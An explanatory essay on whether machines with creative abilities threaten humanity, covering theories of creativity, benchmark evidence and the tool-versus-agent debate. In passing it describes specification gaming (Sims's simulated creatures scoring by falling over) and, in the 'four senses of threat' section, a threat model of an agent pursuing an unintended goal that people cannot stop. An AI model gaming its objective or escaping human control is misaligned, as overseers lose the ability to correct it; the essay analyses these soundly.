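# Do machines that replicate human creative capacities pose a serious threat to humanity?

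## What does it mean for a machine to create, and what would count as a serious threat?

Creative capacities are the abilities to produce things that are new and valuable, whether in art, science, engineering or everyday problem solving. Many people have thought these abilities are what set humans apart. Computer programs now write stories and software, compose songs, draw, prove theorems and propose experiments, with results that vary considerably by field, and some people ask whether building such machines endangers humanity. The question is hard to answer partly because people disagree about whether the programs really create anything, but probably more because "threat" can mean anything from damage to our self-image to extinction.

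### How the machines work

Most of the programs in question are generative models, which developers train on many human works to produce new text, images, sound or code on request. A large language model, the kind that produces text, starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. The developers run passages from books, websites and computer code through it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. A training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters very slightly, so that the model would have given that token a slightly higher probability. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. The developers do not write rules for sonnets into it. Whatever information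 it has about the sonnet form is in its parameters, and even the developers cannot simply read it there. They then train the model further on examples of good answers and ratings of its own answers so that it responds to instructions.

Developers train most image generators differently, by adding random noise to pictures and teaching the program to remove it. The trained program then starts with pure noise and a written description, and removes noise step by step until a picture that fits the description remains.

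A language model responds to a user's request, called the prompt, by generating text one token at a time. At each step, it computes probabilities for the next token, samples one and adds it to the text. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) point out in *Creativity Reconsidered* that developers typically set the sampling so that less likely tokens are sometimes chosen. The same prompt therefore almost never produces the same result twice, though the results are far from random. Some image services also use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before generating a picture, so the picture may reflect words the user never typed.

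An agent, in the engineering sense, is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own means and acting through software. It usually contains a generative model and an ordinary program that gives the model the goal, carries out the commands in its output (search for this, run this code, change this file) and returns the results as new input, until the system meets the goal or hits a limit. If asked to make a slow piece of software faster, a model on its own returns a suggestion, whereas an agent can time the software, find the slow part, rewrite it, run the tests, and discard the rewrite and try something else if a test fails. Much of the worry about creative machines comes from letting the system choose how to reach a goal that a person has set, and so does the dispute over whether such a system is still a tool. Philosophers use the word "agent" differently. Pearson and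 colleagues apply it to any goal-directed system, while many others reserve it for beings that act on conscious intentions.

### New, valuable, and new to whom?

People, processes and products can all be called creative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), most definitions start from the product, and psychologists accept one so widely that it is called the standard definition. Under that definition, a creative product is both new and valuable. Newness alone is not enough, since a meaningless string of letters can be new.

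The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, adds that the product must be surprising, and she distinguishes what is new to the person who thinks of it from what is new in history. Her example is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl has been creative even though Shakespeare had the idea first. This distinction is hard to apply to a program trained on a large share of what people have written, because a reader who admires a line in a machine's poem often cannot tell whether the program put it together or reproduced it from its training data.

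The definition also requires creative things to be valuable, yet a novel instrument of torture seems creative and is certainly not good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways of dealing with this problem. Berys Gaut, a philosopher of art, holds that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. Paisley Livingston requires only that it work as a means to its intended end, and Alison Hills and Alexander Bird drop the value condition altogether. On any of these views, a new method of fraud or of breaking into a computer network can be creative. The definition therefore doesn't guarantee that more creativity in the world, whatever its source, is a benefit.

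Boden also sorts creativity into three kinds, by how the new idea comes about. In combinational creativity someone joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity takes place inside an existing style of thought, whose rules permit far more than anyone has yet tried. English grammar lets a writer put any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens used that freedom when he heaped seven of them on Scrooge. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Schoenberg dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key, and so wrote music that was impossible, in a fairly literal sense, for any composer who kept to it. (The Dickens and Schoenberg examples come from other work of hers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.)

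Writing before today's generative models, she thought that computers could at least appear to do all three. A computer can easily put two ideas together, but finding a combination that has some point takes a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and an equally subtle way of judging links, and she told her readers not to expect this soon. For exploration, she could already cite AARON, a program whose line drawings had hung in the Tate. Some programs could also alter their own rules, but in the picture-making ones she described, a person chose the best images at every generation. She thought the hard part was stating our aesthetic values clearly enough. Training on human works partly overcomes both obstacles, because it gives a model a store of knowledge and a good deal of human taste that nobody has had to state.

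### The thing made and the making of it

On the product view of creativity, a work is creative if it is new and valuable, however it came about. The psychologist Teresa Amabile, quoted by Pearson and colleagues, says that judges should not need to know where a product came from. On the process view, creativity also requires something of the maker, such as intention, understanding or experience. In a favourite example, from Gaut, someone walking through a studio knocks over a set of paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original picture. The picture is new and valuable, but hardly anyone would call the visitor creative. The reasoning is that to call people creative is to praise them, and it makes little sense to praise people for what they did not mean to do.

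In a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Pearson and colleagues want to drop the requirement of conscious intention. They argue that generative models make new and valuable things without any such intention, and that experts and laypeople alike increasingly call the results creative. They conclude that the requirement is mistaken rather than that all these people are misusing the word. They still accept the spilled paint as an objection to the product view. On their account, the visitor to the studio lacks an ability, since there is no reason to think he could do it again. A maker is creative if its inner organisation enables it to produce new and valuable things repeatedly, in a directed way rather than by chance. A stated intention, a run of successes, and a change of approach when the first attempt runs into trouble are all good evidence of this ability, but none is indispensable.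 They count Emily Brontë as creative even though she left only one novel, *Wuthering Heights*, because she planned it, overcame many smaller problems in writing it, and would almost certainly have been able to write another.

The argument from how people talk is rather weak. The three researchers searched books and news for the phrase "creative AI" and found a recent rise (in books, from about 2017), but their counts stop in 2022, and they concede that a count cannot separate writers who think AI is creative from writers who deny it. The counts presumably include some marketing too. A defender of the process view can also answer that many people use the word loosely. The idea of creative ability is stronger because it explains the case of the spilled paint without appealing to consciousness, though it may leave out something that people admire in artists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy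 finds that recent programs plausibly have surprise, originality and spontaneity, but it does not grant them agency, because they do not seem to care or to deserve praise or blame for anything.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

This doubt is older than the electronic computer. In 1840, the English mathematician Charles Babbage lectured in Turin on his Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that he never finished building. The Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of the lectures in French, which Ada Lovelace translated and annotated extensively. The English version was published in October 1843, according to the editor's introduction to Menabrea and Lovelace. In her notes, Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

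Bodleian Libraries' *Ada Lovelace and the Analytical Engine* (2018) recounts that Lovelace also suggested the engine might compose elaborate music of any degree of complexity, and that people might invent arbitrary mathematical laws, set the engine to work on them and obtain results they would not otherwise have thought of. She therefore expected new and valuable products, but denied that the engine would be their originator. In effect, she accepted that the engine could meet the product view's standard for creativity but denied that it could meet the process view's. Many sceptics still hold roughly this position.

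The best-known reply comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in a paper on whether machines can think. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark does not rule out a machine that learns, since she only lacked evidence of one. He then answered two variants of her objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known general principles. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he worked out what to expect from them hastily and carelessly. He suspected that people who find this odd assume that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences.

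The reply about surprise is the weaker of the two. Someone who adds up a column of figures carelessly may be surprised by the correct total, even though the column originated nothing. Turing foresaw the objection that the creative act in such cases is the observer's, and remarked only that finding something surprising takes as much of a creative act when it comes from a man or a book. The reply about teaching is stronger. It does not show that machines originate anything, but anyone who disqualifies a machine for building on what it took in now has to explain why years of looking at other people's pictures do not disqualify a painter. There may be a good explanation, such as that the painter cared about some of those pictures and rebelled against others. But that explanation is about the maker, and a buyer looking at two canvases may not be able to see the difference.

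Machine learning has also changed the facts that Lovelace reasoned from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from 28.4 million moves in professional games and then from some 100 million games against earlier versions of itself. During play it also tried out lines of play that its trained network did not recommend. Its programmers knew how to order it to win without knowing how to order the particular moves it played.

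In an older case, from 1994, the computer artist Karl Sims ran a simulated evolution to produce virtual creatures that could walk, and scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten seconds. Some of the highest-scoring creatures did not walk, but grew tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. Lovelace's sentence is still true of this case in a way, since the program did what Sims had ordered, but he did not know from his order what would happen.

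### Four senses of threat

Suppose that machines do create, at least in the sense of the product view. The conclusion that they threaten humanity still requires a premise connecting their creative work to harm to people. Which premise it requires depends on what people stand to lose.

People might lose standing, meaning the worth and place they are accorded by others and in their own eyes. The argument that creative machines would cause this loss assumes that human worth rests on creating what nothing else can create, or on creating better than anything else. Turing noticed how attached people are to their own superiority. But someone who grounds human worth in the capacity to love and to suffer can read a great novel by a machine without feeling demoted. The process view, which reserves real creativity for beings with intentions, may not be enough to protect human standing. Deng (2024),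 in *Original Creativity, Associative Creativity, and AI*, accepts that machines only recombine what exists and that original creativity needs felt experience and deliberate choice, but is still alarmed. Audiences see the finished work and not the experience behind it, so if they cannot tell human work from machine work, they may stop valuing the part that only humans supply. Deng asserts the limits of machines more than the essay demonstrates them, but the worry does not depend on those limits.

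Welfare is how well people's lives go, including their income, skill and sense of purpose. To show that creative machines seriously threaten welfare, an argument must show that buyers and employers will use them to replace people in creative tasks, and not mainly for augmentation, where the machine makes a person's work more valuable and the person is still needed. It must also show that people will lose more from being replaced than they gain from cheap and plentiful creative work. It doesn't need to settle whether the machine understands anything, since a company that buys a jingle is paying for the jingle. The loss of purpose needs a separate argument, because people can still paint when machines can too. That argument must show that people will in fact give up painting, or will continue but find it hollow.

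Influence here means how much people can shape their culture and institutions. The premise is that much of this influence comes from being useful. Governments and firms pay attention to people partly because they depend on people's work and ideas. If machines supplied both, that reason would weaken. The argument also depends on the claim that votes, laws and property would not make up for the loss. Creative work is especially important here because people steer a society largely through things that somebody has to compose, such as laws, plans, news and stories.

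The claim that creative machines threaten human survival depends on the longest chain of premises. In one version, somebody uses an inventive machine to devise a weapon, and defences fail to keep up. In the other, an artificial agent pursues a goal that nobody quite intended, by means that nobody foresaw, and people cannot stop it in time. Sims's toppling creatures illustrate only the unforeseen means. They could not act outside a simulation, and he could switch them off. A model that only writes superb verse on request comes nowhere near posing either threat.

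How serious any of these losses would be depends on how many people it affects, how badly, and how reversibly. A loss can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. If illustrators lost most of their income, that would be a heavy loss to a fairly small group, and governments or a change in taste could undo some of it. A slight general loss of pride in human achievement would affect billions of people lightly. Extinction would be the most extreme loss on all three measures. Reversibility is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because it can change with time. A society can train new illustrators within a few years while it still has people who can teach drawing, but this would be much harder a generation after the last of those teachers retired. Likelihood has to be judged separately, since a loss may be grave on every measure but very improbable, or modest but already under way. There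 is no agreed point at which harm to some people becomes a threat to humanity, but the phrase would seem to require that the harm reach a large share of humanity and be either deep or very hard to reverse.

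## How well do machines do creative work today?

How much people could lose to creative machines depends partly on how good the machines' work is. This varies widely by field, and within a field it depends on who is judging and how much of the job a person has already done. Most tests follow the product view, because the judges see only the finished work. Many tests also used models that developers have since replaced. Those models' losses are weak evidence about current models, but their wins probably still count.

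### Lists of unrelated words

Psychologists often test creativity through divergent thinking, the ability to find many different answers to an open question. In one classic test, people think up unusual uses for a brick and raters judge each answer, which takes time and depends on the raters' taste. The Divergent Association Task needs no raters. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program measures how far apart they are. The program has a vector (a list of numbers) for every word, computed from the words that often appear near it in a large body of text, so words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The distance between two words is 100 × (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between their vectors. It is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 100 if they are at right angles. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent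 Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *rosemary* and *prickle*, which are further apart than *shoes* and *soccer*. The score is the average distance over all the pairs.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse et al., 2026) compared the scores of 100,000 English-speaking people with those of several models, which produced 500 lists each. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, and Google's Gemini Pro scored about the same. When the researchers raised the setting that makes less likely words more common, GPT-4's average list scored higher than 72% of the human ones. Newer models did not always do better, and GPT-4 Turbo did clearly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4. Several of the models released up to June 2025 beat the average person, but none reached the average of the top half of people, and the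 top tenth scored higher still.

The researchers conclude that fears of AI soon replacing creative professionals are premature, which is a large inference from lists of ten words. They have no data on anyone's occupation, and they admit they are only speculating that the high scorers include many writers and editors. The comparison at the top also somewhat favours people, because the researchers picked the top tenth by their scores on this same test. People chosen for one high score have probably had some luck, and a model's best fifty lists out of 500 would also look better than its average.

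The test has a worse problem. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew nouns at random from a dictionary database and scored them in the same way as the models' lists. They used a different set of vectors, because the usual one tends to reward rare words, and with these no family of models beat the random draw at any setting. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had found that models scored lower when asked for any ten words at all. This shows that the models respond to the instruction, but not that responding to it takes creativity. People's scores on the task do correlate with their scores on other creativity tests, perhaps because people cannot easily recall nouns at random and have to search for them, an obstacle that a program need not face.

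Random words are new but not valuable, and the standard definition of creativity requires both. Nakajima and colleagues therefore required the ten words to relate to a cue as well as differ from one another. For the cue "unity", one model's words included *fragmentation*, *harmony* and *coalition*. Smaller model families often did best on this version, while more advanced ones kept closer to the cue but gave somewhat less varied words. The researchers suspect that training models to give suitable answers reduces this variety, but they did not test this directly.

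Larger models won't necessarily solve the problem. Zhuo and colleagues gave the original task to 35 models, from 14 million parameters to 2.4 trillion, and found that scores rose with size but by less and less. They saw diminishing returns again when the models wrote plot summaries for 250 real films. As in the original task, they scored the plots by the distance between words, but a plot can be original even if its words are plain and closely related. Older studies that used other tests contradict each other, probably because their methods differ, according to *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026). For most purposes, having people read the work is more informative.

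### Prose and music in blind comparisons

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared literary prose by humans and AI models. The human writers had a Master of Fine Arts, the usual degree for creative writers in the United States, and the models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Writers and models received the same task, to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Margaret Atwood, following a detailed description of the content. Readers then saw one human and one machine excerpt side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style. Of the readers, 28 were the study's own writers, who did not judge their own work, and 516 were general readers with a college education. Together they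 made 10,920 judgments.

At first the models worked from only the instructions and some examples. The trained readers preferred the human excerpts by odds of about eight to one on quality and six to one on style. The general readers preferred the machines' writing on quality, by odds of 1.8 to one, and had no clear preference on style.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on the complete works of 30 authors, with a separate version for each author. Both groups of readers then preferred the machine's excerpts. By the study's estimates, trained readers would choose the machine's excerpt 74% of the time on style and 58% on quality, and general readers 80% and 70%. Much of the change seems to come from the loss of certain habits, above all clichés. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the machine excerpts written before fine-tuning but only 3% of those written after.

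This is strong evidence that models can write competently in an existing style. The trained readers' preference on quality is fairly small, but they are a demanding audience, and the models date from 2024. The evidence about originality is much weaker. A model trained on everything Han Kang has published does not need to develop a voice, because she already has. The human writers were not working in their own voices either, so nobody in the study was developing an original one. A 450-word excerpt also leaves out most of what is hard about writing a novel, and Chakrabarty and colleagues say that the models of the time could not keep a long narrative coherent without human steering. The general readers hardly agreed with one another about individual excerpts, so their preference is an overall tendency across many different tastes.

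The best-known figure for music comes from an October 2025 survey by the polling firm Ipsos for the streaming platform Deezer. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries could not tell music made entirely by AI from human-made music. Listeners heard three clips, two by AI and one by people. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

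The Independent reported that 97% of listeners failed to pick the human-made music, which is a higher failure rate than guessing would produce. People who guess will pick the right clip out of three about a third of the time. Even if they had to label each clip separately and tossed a coin for each, one in eight would get all three right. Either the scoring was stricter than the press reports suggest, or something about the clips pushed people towards the wrong answer, as a recording from 1970 may well do. The survey does support the claim that a program can produce a short rock clip that most listeners don't recognise as artificial. But three clips can't represent music in general, and whether listeners can tell clips apart doesn't show which they like better.

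### Research with no answer key

Researchers, unlike writers with a brief, often have to work out what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far of whether agents can do this. In most earlier tests, agents only had to improve a fixed score. Other teams had submitted machine-written papers to blind peer review, and one passed review for a conference workshop in 2025, but a team can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewing at AI conferences is also rather inconsistent. When two committees at NeurIPS, one of the largest, reviewed the same papers, the results showed that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review.

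Kirgis and colleagues asked AI agents to write papers on the central questions of two good papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about how to detect that the data going into a certain kind of model has drifted away from what the model was built for. Because the findings were not online, the agents could not have looked them up or learned them in training. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, additional computing credit, and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

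The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Humans only helped with logistics, extended the deadline and asked for more readable writing. This surprised people who knew the field. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

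The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, but the agents dropped them after small, badly designed tests. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They asked AI reviewers for comments, and the reviewers raised many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but never reconsidered the design. One human reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work.

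Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same question in their own way, which could easily have made them hard to please. But it is hard to attribute the whole result to bias, because both papers ran over the conference's page limit, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and a second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different surrounding software, went wrong in nearly all the same ways. The paper on personas received 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark, and 1 out of 4 for clarity. Its agent also made a minor finding that interested the experts, so the paper does not seem to have failed simply for lack of new ideas.

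### Open problems in mathematics

Machines have done their most impressive original work in mathematics, which is unusually well suited to testing them. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a small program to check every step, so nobody has to trust the author. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

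In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem. The problem, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, is to find the largest number of pairs that can lie exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in the plane. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose and had no special training for mathematics.

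Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, has been critical of the enthusiasm around AI's solutions to them. In a paper with Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI, he writes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to known techniques. But he counts the unit distance result and two others as a watershed, because they settled famous problems on which mathematicians had published many papers.

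*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) attempts to measure properly how well models can solve open mathematical problems. Company announcements are poor evidence of this, as the mathematician Terence Tao has complained, because companies publicise successes and not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 open problems on his site. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. It gets one attempt, $300 and 72 hours of working time, with an offline library of mathematics papers and no human guidance. The best of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four solved none.

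This result probably understates the models' ability, since a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, or reach its spending limit before it finishes writing. The number of solved problems has also risen quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions from any source. OpenAI supplied many of these at once, in a release that did not follow the benchmark's rules. The score of two out of 68 is best read as what one model could do in one try for $300 a problem.

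AI systems did better in First Proof, a project that tested them on problems mathematicians had solved but never published. Scientific American reported mixed results in the first round. In the second, the organisers ran four systems themselves and sent 39 solutions to thirty referees for double-blind review. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. These were real research problems with short proofs, though probably easier than the ones Bloom chose.

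### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, including the solutions to so many of Bloom's problems. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, from geometry to theoretical computer science. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. This partly answers Tao's complaint, because it shows how many problems the model tried. If the results hold up, the model produced very roughly one publishable group of results for every eleven problems. OpenAI estimated that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of its commercial ChatGPT Pro service.

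Whether OpenAI's mathematics papers hold up is only partly settled. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. It revised 14 others, correcting proofs, hypotheses and citations. News reports differ on who found the mistakes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* says that researchers identified errors in some of the papers, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit. Fakti.bg also reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company released about half of the results without full verification. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

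Three withdrawals out of 722 would be an excellent record if people had checked the rest, but they mostly haven't, so the early count reflects how far the checking had got more than how many errors there are. The results with Lean proofs are much better supported than the others, and Epoch AI now lists as solved the problems from Bloom's set that the release resolved. For the rest, somebody has to read the papers, which seems to be difficult. Researchers found some passages that made no sense and some results that others had already obtained, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes how a senior colleague of its academic author tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that at a journal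 "it would have gone straight into the bin".

A proof's readability affects its value to mathematicians. They want to know that a statement is true, and they also want a proof that they can learn from and use on the next problem. A correct but unreadable proof establishes the truth of the statement but gives them very little to learn from or use again. The unit distance result provided both, partly because people wrote the companion paper.

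### Whose discovery?

Human help of that kind makes it hard to say how much a machine contributed to a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A research group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). The two accounts could both be true, since "helped" can describe a large or small contribution. If the group is right, people chose the system and worked on it for years before Claude contributed anything. Measuring what Claude added would require comparing the final result with what the group already knew.

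A more bitter dispute arose in mathematics the same month. OpenAI said an unreleased model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions and carries a $1 million prize. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, Information Age reports. Alpöge has been willing to credit machines. In July he had presented a counterexample to another famous conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, and said it was found using Claude.

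Companies sometimes state how they divide the credit between their staff and the machine. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from August 2026, says that staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs, while the system generated the mathematical arguments. Outside experts objected that some of the arguments used existing ideas without proper citation, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. So even if nobody at OpenAI supplied an idea, some ideas may have come from other mathematicians' published work.

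To some extent this is true of all research. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques in new ways, and that experts may need a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. Turing's point about the seed planted by teaching applies to mathematicians too. But a mathematician who uses somebody's idea can normally say whose it was, and readers can ask. With a model, readers depend on what its developer chooses to publish, and OpenAI did not publish the prompts for the October release. The rules of Bloom's test make the model's contribution much clearer, because everyone knows what it was given and what it could consult. But those rules also seem to limit what models achieve, and the most striking results come from companies that set their own conditions.

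### Fluency, originality and choosing what to do

The first of three easily confused abilities is fluent competence, which means doing well the kind of thing that people already know how to do. Current systems have a great deal of it. They can write a page in an established literary style, run a long series of experiments without supervision, and produce a passable rock clip. Blind comparisons measure this ability better than the other two, because judges can recognise good work of a familiar kind.

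Originality is harder to find in machines' work, but there is some. If the outside mathematicians checked the unit distance proof correctly, a model found a construction that experts had thought did not exist. Most of this work is exploratory in Boden's sense, since it keeps to existing rules. One complaint about the October manuscripts is that they have not opened up new areas of mathematical understanding, but it often takes much longer than a few weeks to see what a new idea leads to. The literary tests, in which the task was imitation, produced no comparable example of originality.

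The ability these studies test least is choosing what is worth doing, which includes picking a good question, noticing that a surprising result matters, and giving up on an approach that isn't working. In nearly every case above, people did most of this. The prose writers and models worked from a description of the content, Erdős and others posed the mathematical problems, Bloom selected the 68, and OpenAI decided which of its model's results were significant enough to publish. Kirgis and colleagues also supplied the question but left many more of the other choices to the agents, and the agents did worst at those choices. The collaborators disagree about whether to call the failure a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to get locked into an early idea.

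This weakness may not last. The AI reviewers in the same experiment criticised the agents' papers for many of the right reasons, which suggests that the models could recognise bad research better than they could avoid producing it. If AI reviewers were reliable, developers could train agents on their verdicts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable. Testing whether the AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad would require showing them both.

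## Is a machine that creates a tool or something more?

In most of the cases so far, people chose the problem and judged the result, while a machine did much of the work in between. It is therefore natural to call the machine a tool, as the composer David Cope did with his own composing program. On this tool view, the effects of AI systems depend on the people and institutions that use them. Systems that decide and invent for themselves, however, differ in kind from all earlier tools according to the agent view.

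If creative machines are tools, the danger comes from their owners and users and from bad laws. But if they are agents, decent owners and sensible laws may not be enough to prevent harm, because a machine may do something that no person chose.

### A way of using what other people know

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) give the tool view its broadest form. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they argue that large models belong with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. All of these let people use information that others have gathered, and none of them is a mind.

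The market price of bread compresses the harvest, the fuel and the wages behind it into one number, which is all a buyer needs to know. The price is easy to use because it leaves out nearly everything. A language model compresses a vast body of writing in a comparable way, and its users can also rework that material, such as by turning ornate prose into plain language. Farrell and colleagues say that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers, though the chatbot's manner hides all these people. The researchers think we see a character in the chatbot because we find large systems hard to think about, and they place chatbots in a line of invented figures that includes Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

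Farrell and colleagues argue that large models lack the abilities that make humans and other animals agents. Agents perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise those models against evidence, and set themselves new goals. In the view of Farrell and colleagues, a large model only produces text and images, with no conception of truth, and enlarging it will not change that. They accept that some future artificial system might do all of the things agents do, but they treat this as a separate debate.

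Farrell and Shalizi take the argument further in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, calling it a "category error" to see large models as emerging self-motivated agents. They add that developers who train a model to do well on average accept worse results in rare cases in exchange for better ones in common cases, so such models should be weakest with anything really new. This fits the clichés in the machine-written prose that trained readers disliked. The unit distance result fits less well, although a system that is weak at novelty on average can still occasionally succeed.

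The argument fits a model on its own much better than an agent. An agent that runs a test, reads the error message and tries something else does perceive and act, if only inside a computer. It also revises its plans, though Kirgis and colleagues found that research agents do this badly. Of the items on the list, setting new goals is the hardest to find in current systems, since they normally start from a goal that a person gave them.

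The origin of a model's abilities also doesn't settle whether it can act. A company is a social technology too, and pools what many people know, but it pursues aims, signs contracts and can be sued. Farrell and Shalizi could answer that a company acts only through its staff. That was true of every company until recently, but it becomes less true as companies hand work to software agents.

### AI as normal technology

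The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay also written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI a tool that people can and should remain in control of. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. Their thesis is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Evidence for one part is often no evidence for the others, though readers often accept or reject all three together.

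Narayanan and Kapoor argue that today's systems are not humanlike intelligences, and that thinking of them that way does not help anyone understand their effects. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think a machine should be compared with a person who also has the machine, since comparing it with an unaided person is misleading. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than that person.

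*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response from 2026, objects that this claim is true by definition, because it always compares the machine with a human who uses the machine, so every improvement in the machine also counts as an improvement in the human. The response cites chess as a warning. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer, and he argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest program alone. According to the response, the human had stopped adding anything by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the human adds little in chess, but they attribute this to the computer's speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. Predicting protein shapes looks like a counterexample. The response reports that people had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and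 speed was not what held them back.

The objection seems right about the definition. Whether a person adds anything to a machine has to be found out task by task, and in chess a person already adds nothing. In the research test by Kirgis and colleagues, a person who told the agents to drop a bad design would probably have added a great deal.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform economies over decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of a similar delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also point out that much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down, so a model cannot learn it by reading.

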